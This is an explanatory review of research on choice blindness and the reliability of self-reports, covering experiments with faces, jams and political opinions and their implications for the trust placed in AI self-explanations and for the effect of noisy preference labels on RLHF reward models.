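# Choice blindness and the reliability of self-reports in people and AI systems

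## What people can report about their own choices

Choice blindness is a person's failure to report that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected. Researchers disagree about whether people also fail to notice the switch. The psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues introduced the term in 2005, after an experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, participants then explained their choice while holding the photograph they had rejected. One participant, defending a rejected face, said they preferred a woman wearing earrings. PsyBlog's *At the Heart of Attraction Lies Confusion* lists this among the reasons that participants appeared to have made up.

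The experiment bears on an older question about how far to trust self-reports, which are what a person or an AI system says about its own choices, reasons or inner states. The question now matters in practice because of language models, programs that learn from text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and hold conversations. Developers shape many of these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. If people will sometimes justify an option they rejected, their comparisons may be a poorer record of what they want than developers assume. Researchers also ask models to explain their own outputs, and treat the explanations as evidence about how the models work. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) proposes developing models'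 capacity to introspect as another way to understand them, besides studying individual neurons and circuits.

Introspection means learning about one's own mental states from the inside, rather than inferring them from behaviour or general knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of someone who discovers that they are angry by seeing their face in a mirror. They have learned something about their mind but have not introspected. A self-report can therefore be true without coming from introspection. It can also be a confabulation, which is a sincere but ungrounded account of one's own choice or reasons. For AI systems, the term means only that the account is ungrounded and implies nothing about sincerity.

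Much of the dispute over self-reports comes from confusing three questions that they can answer. Suppose a shopper has just picked a jar of jam. "Which one did you choose?" is about an event that others could also have seen. "What were you thinking as you chose?" is about passing thoughts and feelings. "What made you choose it?" is about a cause. If the shopper answers that it was the nice label, they are claiming that they would have been less likely to take the jar without that label. A person could answer the first two questions perfectly and still get the third wrong.

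### Where explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are often wrong about the reasons for their choices. Other psychologists had already doubted that people can observe their own higher mental processes, but their evidence came from perception and memory, where people tend to have no explanation to give. For example, most people asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name can only answer that it came to them. But the same people can easily give reasons for taking a job or liking a friend, and a sceptic about introspection has to explain how they do so.

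Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot report accurately how a stimulus affected their judgement, and sometimes do not even know that the stimulus, or their response to it, existed. They also concluded that when people explain themselves, they may be applying a theory about which causes plausibly produce which effects, usually one they share with the people around them, rather than remembering the process. In their view, when the explanation is correct, it is because the theory happened to fit the case. On this account, a guest who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there has asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties and checked that their worst enemies were absent.

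This account allows that people can often report causes accurately. It predicts that they will do so when the real cause comes readily to mind, seems like the sort of thing that would produce the effect, and has few plausible rivals that had no effect. Someone who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly say why they dislike the stranger. Reports are less accurate when the cause is an odd one. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Pairs like "ocean–moon" doubled the frequency of the intended answers (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

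Nisbett and Wilson produced the best-known demonstration by accident, while running what looked like a consumer survey in shops to test whether smell could influence people's judgements of clothes. The smells had no effect, but the position of the items did. In one version, 378 passers-by judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was of the best quality, and explained why. The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers tend to wait until they have seen the whole row before choosing, which would favour whatever they see last.

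The shoppers in this study were mistaken about why shoppers favored the fourth pair so much more often than the first. They knew which pair they had chosen, and the interviewers swapped nothing. The study also doesn't show that anyone misreported their thoughts. A shopper may well have thought, while handling the fourth pair, that the knit felt finer, and may have reported that thought faithfully.

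Even that mistake is easier to attribute to the group than to any one shopper. About a quarter of them would have chosen the right-most pair with no position effect at all, so a shopper who denied being influenced by position may have been right, though the denials cannot all be correct. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the stimuli they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient for the response, in which case people could be right to name something else as more important. They also conceded that people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner pursued this second kind of concern in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) and concluded that the data do not hold up under an analysis of what participants thought the experimenters expected of them.

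Nisbett and Wilson relied on a comparison with outsiders to show where people's explanations come from, because errors alone would not show this. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. A separate group, who never saw the file, said how such details would influence them.

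For intelligence, where the culture has firm ideas about what ought to count, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the details, and observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups gave similar answers whether or not they were accurate, with correlations between the groups of 0.77 to 0.99. Based on these results, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could produce from a general description.

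### Process, content and cause

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from this experiment by Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. The correlations rest on little data, since each compares group averages across only five details. Averaging also hides whatever individual readers knew about how their own judgements differed from the average reader's.

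Smith and Miller also objected that nothing could count against the thesis. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have excellent knowledge of what they called private facts, such as their sensations, the focus of their attention, their evaluations and their plans. They denied access only to the processes behind these, and they never defined a process. Suppose someone explains their own behaviour better than an observer could, because they know they have always loathed strangers who slap them on the back. Nisbett and Wilson would attribute this to knowledge of content. Correct reports therefore never count as evidence of access to processes, even though wrong reports count as evidence against it. This seems a fair objection to their third conclusion. It has less force against the comparison with observers, which is a test people can pass or fail, provided that nobody attributes every pass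 to knowledge of content afterwards.

Smith and Miller thought it more productive to ask under what conditions people have access to their own mental processes. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they attended to and still hold in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud during a task voices exactly that material. Someone who answers a question afterwards can draw on it only if it is still there and the question is about it; otherwise they have to infer an answer. The evidence for reports made during a task is strong. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants stated the rule they were following on every trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. But this shows accuracy about an intention, which is much easier to report than the influences that led to it.

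Under Ericsson and Simon's model, many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked for the wrong information. Some questions gave so much background that people could answer without consulting their memories. Others asked for information that participants had never had in memory, such as why they behaved differently from people in another experimental condition. The stocking study did this, since no shopper had compared their actual choice with the one they would have made from a row in a different order. Ericsson and Simon also blamed delay. They thought the gap before questioning was usually long enough for the relevant information to have left short-term memory, whereas Nisbett and Wilson say that the questions mostly came immediately, often within seconds. The two sides are close on what people can report, however. Ericsson and Simon point out that their model places in short-term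 memory the same private facts that Nisbett and Wilson say people can report.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, goes further and argues that causes were never the proper object of introspection. It claims that sceptics wrongly took the target to be the psychological causes of a decision process rather than the process itself, and that they mistook reasoning and retrospection for introspection. The second point fits ordinary philosophical usage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers confine introspection to mental life that is current or only just past.

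This defence of introspection looks sound, but it is little help to people who rely on explanations. "I chose these for the knit" is a causal claim, and people who ask why someone made a choice generally want to know the cause. If introspection can't supply the cause, the answer came from somewhere else, which is most of what Nisbett and Wilson argued.

### How well people know their own weights

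People can be wrong about the causes of their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in ordinary choices between options with several features. They ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, using a table that listed nine attributes of each option. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

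To find out what had influenced each person's choices, the researchers fitted mathematical models to them. The textbook model gives an option the value *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉, where each *x* is the option's score on an attribute and each *w* is the weight the person puts on that attribute. The person then tends to pick the option with the higher total. Many people instead take shortcuts, either by deciding on a single attribute, by counting all the attributes they care about equally, or by noting which option is better on each attribute but ignoring by how much. The textbook model fitted only 40 per cent of participants. Earlier researchers had assumed that it fitted everybody, so they had probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

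The weights people said they gave to each attribute were similar to the weights fitted to their choices, with an average correlation within a person of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

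Morris and colleagues then compared participants with outside observers in a more demanding test than Nisbett and Bellows had used. Each observer saw all the choices of one original participant and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights and method. The original participants had no such bonus but still did better. Their average correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes and five times as much for films.

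The correlation was higher than most experts expected. The researchers described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were further off than graduate students, with an average guess of 0.32.

The participants' high accuracy is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's case. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right under conditions close to these, where all nine attributes were visible in a table and were sensible reasons for renting a home. The participants' advantage over observers is harder for them to explain, because they expected outsiders to do about as well. They could still reply that participants drew on private content, such as memories of past choices or theories about their own tastes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, though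 they do not rule it out. Experience with renting or with films did not predict accuracy, and observers who were demographically similar to their partner did no better than those who were not.

The task also doesn't test whether people can report a position bias like the one in the stockings study. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two options, and they asked only about attributes and shortcuts, so a participant biased towards the option on the right would never have had to explain that bias. Morris and colleagues suggest that a future test could add subtle visual cues that alter people's choices and see whether people can report the change.

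People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits that the researchers measured explained the differences. Those traits included people's ratings of their own insight, so feeling that one knows one's reasons is apparently a poor guide to knowing them. Accuracy may also vary across kinds of choice. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that had the most estimated influence on their choices, compared with about 11 per cent expected from random ranking. People may know their reasons less well when choosing food. But 27 choices are few for estimating the weights of nine attributes (Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100), so some of the mismatch probably comes from measurement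 error.

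## The choice blindness experiments and what they show

The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings knew which pair they had picked. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people keep track of what they chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, participants also had to explain their choice. Three of those six were swap trials, in which the experimenter gave participants the photograph they had rejected as if they had picked it.

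The experimenter swapped the photographs with a card trick, using a second card hidden behind each photograph that showed the other face. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter flipped the photographs down and slid the hidden card across the table, using the sleeve of the moving arm to cover the photograph the participant had chosen. The participant picked up the card and explained the choice while looking at the rejected face. The switch took about two seconds. The swaps came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, so every participant had completed six trials without a swap before the first one.

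The researchers varied how long participants could look at each pair (two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked) and how alike the faces in the swapped pairs were. Independent raters had given one set of pairs an average similarity of 5.7 and the other 3.4, on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar).

Johansson and colleagues excluded two participants who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swap trials. In 46 of these (13 per cent), participants showed during the trial that they had noticed, which is called concurrent detection. Any hint that something had gone wrong counted. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but even those who also had the less similar faces caught no more than 27 per cent this way. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no difference. Failure to look doesn't seem to explain the missed swaps, because eye-tracking in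 an earlier computerised version with 18 participants confirmed that they attended to the pictures both before choosing and while explaining.

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed everyone. They first asked what participants had thought of the experiment, then described a hypothetical experiment of this kind and asked whether they would notice the swaps. Of those who had missed every swap, 84 per cent believed that they would. The researchers then revealed the trick. Anyone who claimed to have noticed could pick out the swapped photographs from the full set, which counted as retrospective detection. Even including people who also picked out photographs that nobody had swapped, participants detected no more than 26 per cent of swaps in total.

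### The reasons people gave

Swapping the photographs can show that a particular person's explanation is wrong, which the stocking study could not do. If someone chooses a photograph of a blonde woman, is handed one of a dark-haired woman and says they chose her for her dark hair, that cannot have been the reason. Some participants gave explanations of this kind. Others mentioned something true only of the woman they had chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Others gave explanations that would have fitted either woman, such as that she had a nice face.

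Johansson and colleagues then compared the explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones. Raters who did not know which were which scored them from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, and the two sets of scores did not differ. The explanations were also similar in length, tense and amount of laughter. After a swap, people were no more likely to be unable to give a reason. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5 per cent of explanations.

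This similarity led Johansson and colleagues to raise what they called a radical reading. People confabulate when they explain a swapped choice, and their explanations of real choices look just the same, so perhaps they confabulate those too. On this reading, anyone who takes an ordinary explanation to be true needs to argue for it.

The similarity between explanations on swapped and ordinary trials is weak evidence that they have the same origin. A made-up reason can be as detailed and confident as a remembered one, so telling them apart requires an independent check. On swap trials, the researchers could check whether a reason fitted the chosen face or the rejected one. Johansson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not do this on ordinary trials. The participant was holding the chosen face on those trials, so a made-up reason would fit it as well as a remembered one. The explanations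 were also very short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, which left little room for differences to show up in the ratings.

Other studies give more direct evidence about where ordinary explanations come from. People's advantage over observers in the study by Morris and colleagues would be hard to explain if people always invented their reasons for ordinary choices. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) scanned people's brains as they explained swapped choices and found activity in the network that people use to understand other people's minds. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves much as they explain others. But it would support the radical reading only if explanations of real choices came from the same process.

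### Noticing a swap without reporting it

The radical reading also assumes that people who explained a swapped choice thought it was theirs. The 2005 results can't establish this, because they count what people reported. A participant can notice a swap, say nothing, and explain what is attractive about the face in front of them without believing they chose it. Their explanation is a confabulation only if they sincerely offer it as the reason for their choice.

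In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for covert detection, in which people notice a swap during the trial but do not report it. In their first experiment, 41 people viewed 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. On eight trials, the computer then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before participants explained their choice. Meanwhile, an eye-tracker recorded their pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all the pictures.

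Participants reported 56.4 per cent of the 328 swaps on the spot, and 92.1 per cent either then or afterwards. They later identified 115 of 138 swaps that they had let pass without comment. The first swap is especially informative because participants had little reason to be suspicious yet. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported it at the time, but 31 later identified it. Some people seem to have waited until they were sure before reporting a swap. At the second swap, one participant remarked that this was the second time they had seen a picture they had not selected.

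Ten participants reported nothing during the experiment. Nine of them said afterwards they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures anyway. Grassi and colleagues say these eight confabulated. But if the participants knew they had picked the other picture, they were going along with the task rather than confabulating.

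The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, similar to those used in 2005, and its results were less striking. The 23 participants reported 59.8 per cent of swaps at once and 71.7 per cent at once or afterwards, but they later identified only 20 of 68 swaps that they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues pool the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the unreported swaps, an average that combines 83 per cent for the colour photographs with 29 per cent for the faces. The figure for faces may be too low, since participants also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps that they had reported aloud. Even so, it is well above the 9 per cent of unswapped pairs that they marked by mistake, so they were not just guessing.

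Identifying a swap later does not prove that a participant noticed it at the time. Someone who remembers explaining a photograph of a lake, and now sees it beside one they much prefer, could infer that the computer had swapped them. Answers given before the researchers revealed the swaps are better evidence. When participants in the first experiment were asked at that stage whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures, including some of the ten who had not mentioned them earlier.

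The pupil measurements don't depend on memory, but they are harder to interpret. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more on swap trials than on ordinary ones, even when they did not report the swap. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise. They acknowledge that Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier found a similar widening and attributed it to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues' data leave this possibility open, because in the second experiment pupils also widened on swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. The first experiment had usable pupil data from only 16 such trials, too few to settle the question.

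Covert detection therefore seems common in computerised tasks, at least with pictures that people can easily remember. It is less clear how common it was in 2005. Grassi and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reluctant to accuse an experimenter of a trick face to face. But that reluctance would have to be very strong to explain why participants reported just one retrospective detection when Johansson and colleagues asked whether they had found anything odd about the experiment.

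Some people also miss swaps even when told to look for them. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, told participants in an online experiment to look out for swaps, and found that people still took rejected options for their own choices. Johansson and colleagues had been sure in 2005 that most participants would spot the swaps immediately if given such a warning. So Grassi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their results suggest "no failure of detection". Their experiments show that not reporting a swap is poor evidence of not noticing it.

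### When people catch the swap

In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they were confident in their choice. In the experiment with faces, they also reported more swaps when the two faces differed more in attractiveness.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, found a similar effect of distinctness with jam and tea. At a supermarket in Sweden, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and were then asked to sample it again while explaining why they preferred it. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so the experimenters could swap the chosen product for the other by turning the jars over. Shoppers noticed about 14 per cent of swaps at once and about a third in total. That total includes shoppers who thought the second sample tasted different, perhaps sweeter or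 stronger, without realising that it was the other jam. Shoppers noticed swaps more often with the most distinct pairs than with the most similar, but they still missed more than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam.

Hall and colleagues doubt that many shoppers noticed a swap and hid it. Shoppers had little reason to be afraid of saying that a jam tasted different, and those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those who had received the right jar. This is reasonable evidence that hiding was not widespread in the supermarket, although someone who had decided to go along with the mistake might also have reported high confidence.

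Giving people a small stake in their choice has not made them catch more swaps. Hall and colleagues promised half of the shoppers the product they chose as a gift. This made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers promised a gift caught only 19.6 per cent of swaps, against 46.3 per cent for the rest. In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, a better chance of winning a voucher made no difference either. Familiarity and strong attitudes may help people notice swaps more than rewards do. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of swaps, and others in which people were more likely to catch changes to their answers on topics they had strong attitudes about.

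Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer crash for some participants after the first of three swaps. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or ineptly. Among participants who had met the inept researcher, 44 per cent reported the next swap, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of those who had seen no crash. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed reliably. Doubts about the researcher may have made people look more closely, or made them more willing to report what they had already noticed.

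In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested another explanation for missed swaps, that people forget their original answers. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings altered by three points. Participants caught 40.5 per cent of the changes. Later, the researchers told them that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. Participants recalled the exact original for 52.3 per cent of the altered ratings they had caught and 42.7 per cent of those they had missed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They gave the altered rating less than 3 per cent of the time.

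So people who miss a change usually still remember their original rating, unless they were just rating the faces again. Sagana and colleagues suspect a subtle failure of recognition. Covert detection would also explain the result, because someone who remembers giving a face an 8 and says nothing when shown a 5 may still have noticed the change.

### What the chooser fails to know

If a participant really has missed the swap, the natural description is that they are wrong about which face they chose. Some philosophers argue that another description fits at least some of the experiments better. On their view, seeing the rejected option presented as one's own choice can change what one prefers. A participant who then explains why they like it is correctly reporting a preference they now have, but doesn't know that their preference has changed or what changed it.

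Later experiments support this view, finding that people often go on to prefer the option they were given, and that the same happens with moral and political opinions. People also change their minds outside the laboratory, and nobody accuses them of not knowing what they want. Grassi and colleagues add that some of their participants seem to have changed their minds knowingly. One said that the two pictures had looked alike but the one they had been given was more vivid, and later correctly identified the swap.

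But even if participants' preferences changed, only part of what they said could be true. When the experimenters asked why they had chosen a face, some answered in the past tense, saying they chose her because of her hair or her smile. Someone who has come to like a face may be right that they like its smile. They are still wrong that they chose that face, and its smile can't have caused them to choose the other one.

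There is also some evidence that people work out which option they chose partly from what they saw themselves do. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, had 80 people choose between faces by moving a cursor to one of two face-down cards. Participants could press a button if they preferred the other face. When the computer swapped the faces, they accepted the result on 77 per cent of trials. They may have noticed some of these swaps and left the button alone because they liked both faces, so the figure doesn't measure how often swaps went unnoticed.

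In another condition, the computer forced the cursor towards the wrong card but then revealed the face that the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face on 59 per cent of these trials, and were very confident in doing so. Presumably they had felt the cursor move towards the wrong card and concluded that the face revealed was the wrong one. This was a sensible conclusion after seeing both faces for only three seconds, but they reached it by watching the cursor, much as an onlooker would have.

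## Stated preferences as a signal for training AI

If people will defend a face they rejected as their own choice, they may do the same with an opinion. Opinions are closer than choices between faces to what developers collect for RLHF, because annotators (the people who compare the AI's answers) often have to judge whether an answer is harmful, fair or appropriate.

### Swapped opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated abstract principles. The rest rated current issues, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper with the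 original statements on it had stuck to the back of the clipboard. On the page underneath, two of the three statements had the opposite meaning, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants corrected 44.4 per cent of the reversed principles and 50.0 per cent of the reversed issues, including a few that they mentioned only afterwards. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which side each explanation supported. For 53 per cent of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation argued for the opposite of the original opinion. Strong opinions gave only partial protection, since participants accepted 31.4 per cent of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Politeness is a weaker explanation here than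 in the face experiments, because anyone who noticed a reversal could say they had misread the statement, and most of those who made corrections said something like this.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a similar trick on voters shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line running from the left-wing coalition to the right-wing one, then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the first. Another 47 kept their own answers. Everyone then explained some of the answers on their sheet, worked out with the experimenter which coalition the answers favoured, and marked their voting intention again.

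Participants corrected 22 per cent of the altered answers they discussed, and 92 per cent accepted a total that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the altered total, compared with 1.7 in the control group. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48 per cent were open to changing coalition, but this is a generous count because only 10 per cent switched sides. Another 19 per cent became undecided, 6 per cent stopped being undecided, and 12 per cent were undecided both before and after. The effect on voting may not be general, since *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Participants there also "corrected" about 7 per cent of unaltered answers, so some corrections in these experiments are probably ordinary changes of mind.

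*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, on whether altered opinions last. A tablet secretly moved two of each participant's ratings across the midpoint of a 100-point scale, and the researchers didn't reveal this until a week later. Participants corrected about half of these changes. When they rated the same statements again minutes later, they had changed sides on 73 and 67 per cent of the altered answers they had accepted. A week later the figures were 41 and 47 per cent, compared with 12 and 17 per cent for unaltered answers. Accepting an alteration moved ratings about 10 points further among participants who had to explain their answers than among those who only read them back.

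These percentages may exaggerate the effect, because participants had been less confident about the altered answers they accepted than about the ones they corrected. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, corrected or not, and the unaltered ones. By that comparison, the alteration moved ratings by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by 5 to 7 points after a week.

The unaltered answers matter more for training AI, since nobody deliberately misinforms annotators about what they chose. Participants were still on the same side for 83 to 88 per cent of those answers after a week.

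### Whether a swap changes the next choice

Face experiments allow a simpler test, because people can make the same choice twice. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, swapping the chosen face for the rejected one on three trials, and then had them choose again from all the pairs without any swaps. Participants repeated their original choice 93.3 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, 56.6 per cent after a swap, and 43.8 per cent after a swap they had not detected.

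People look longer at a face they have to explain, and they may like it more because it is familiar. In a second experiment, 20 participants repeated their choices on 83.3 per cent of ordinary trials and 61.6 per cent of swap trials. Another 20 held either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing which it was. Those who held the rejected face still repeated their original choice 78.3 per cent of the time, so familiarity could explain only part of the effect.

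Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, suspected that the order of the questions had contributed to the change in preferences. In the first experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants rated both faces right after explaining their choice, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen. Taya and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore rate every face separately, in random order, about six minutes after choosing. Swaps still narrowed the gap between ratings of chosen and rejected faces (0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 when participants had neither seen a face again nor explained their choice). But participants rated the rejected face higher in only 23.8 per cent of swapped pairs, compared with 14.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When 25 of them rated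 the faces again about two weeks later, the swaps no longer made any difference.

Question order can't explain the result of the second experiment by Johansson and colleagues, which had no ratings. The studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Someone who sees the same pair again may remember being told which face they picked and stick to it, whereas someone giving a separate rating has nothing to be consistent with. A swap seems to change how much people like a face, but the change is small and fades. Some of the larger effect on repeated choices may come from a wish to be consistent.

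### How comparisons become scores

Annotators can't compare every answer that an AI model might give. Developers therefore use their comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and those scores guide the training or selection of answers. The usual approach assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

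Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by adjusting the scores to reduce −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), a penalty that is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

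Suppose people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time. With plenty of accurate labels, the score gap settles at 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.80. If a random 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, A wins 74 per cent of the recorded comparisons (90 per cent of its original 80, plus 10 per cent of B's 20), and the gap falls to 1.05.

| Labels flipped at random | Comparisons that A wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
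| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

If most raters prefer response A to response B, random labelling errors shrink A's lead, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Flipping 22 per cent of them would cut the lead by nearly half, and a smaller lead takes more labels to detect.

The formula also allows for people who waver. The 80 per cent could mean that four in five annotators always prefer A, or that every annotator picks A four times out of five, and both produce the same scores. Wavering is therefore less of a threat to RLHF than errors biased in one direction, which can give the worse answer the higher score however many labels developers collect.

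### From unreported swaps to wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in the kind of comparisons used to train reward models. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. On ten trials, the next page showed a single answer, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. On four of those ten, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

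The participants' justifications suggest that fewer of them accepted the swapped answer. Only 21 per cent of the justifications drew on the answer shown, while 34.5 per cent matched the participant's original choice and 35.5 per cent were too vague to match to either. One participant, for example, praised an answer for its detail about what Columbus wanted, which was in the answer they had picked but not in the one on the screen. Participants whose reasons fitted their original choice may have noticed the swap, or may have written from memory without reading the page closely. In either case, they seem to have known what they liked about the answer they chose.

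Wu separately trained reward models on a public set of about 160,000 comparisons after flipping some of the labels. Flipping 16 per cent halved the average score gap in a small model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and flipping 33 per cent halved it in a model with 2 billion. The 22 per cent in the worked example lies between them, so this loss is about what the formula predicts. The loss is also hard to detect with the usual check, accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the human-preferred answer the higher score. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

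Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the unflipped labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, as expected, since such labels contain no information. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought that selection was working.

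Flipping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu considers this especially worrying because people are more prone to choice blindness when their preference is weak. But this test reversed every label in the targeted group. An annotator who can't decide between two close answers would pick the worse one only about half the time, which would do much less damage.

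Wu concludes that annotators fail to detect swapped preferences and that reward models absorb "the resulting label instability". The experiments don't establish this connection. Participants clicked on the answer they preferred before they saw anything false, and a real platform would record that click as the label. Real platforms don't then swap the answers. Wu's participants also had to recognise a single unlabelled text from memory, whereas Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen. The 91 per cent is therefore the rate at which people accepted a false record of their choice. It doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, so it can't be compared with the 16 or 33 per cent that halved the signal.

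Wu also points out that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. But those labels came from other people, and two annotators with stable but opposite tastes would disagree every time, so low agreement doesn't by itself show that anyone's preferences are unstable.

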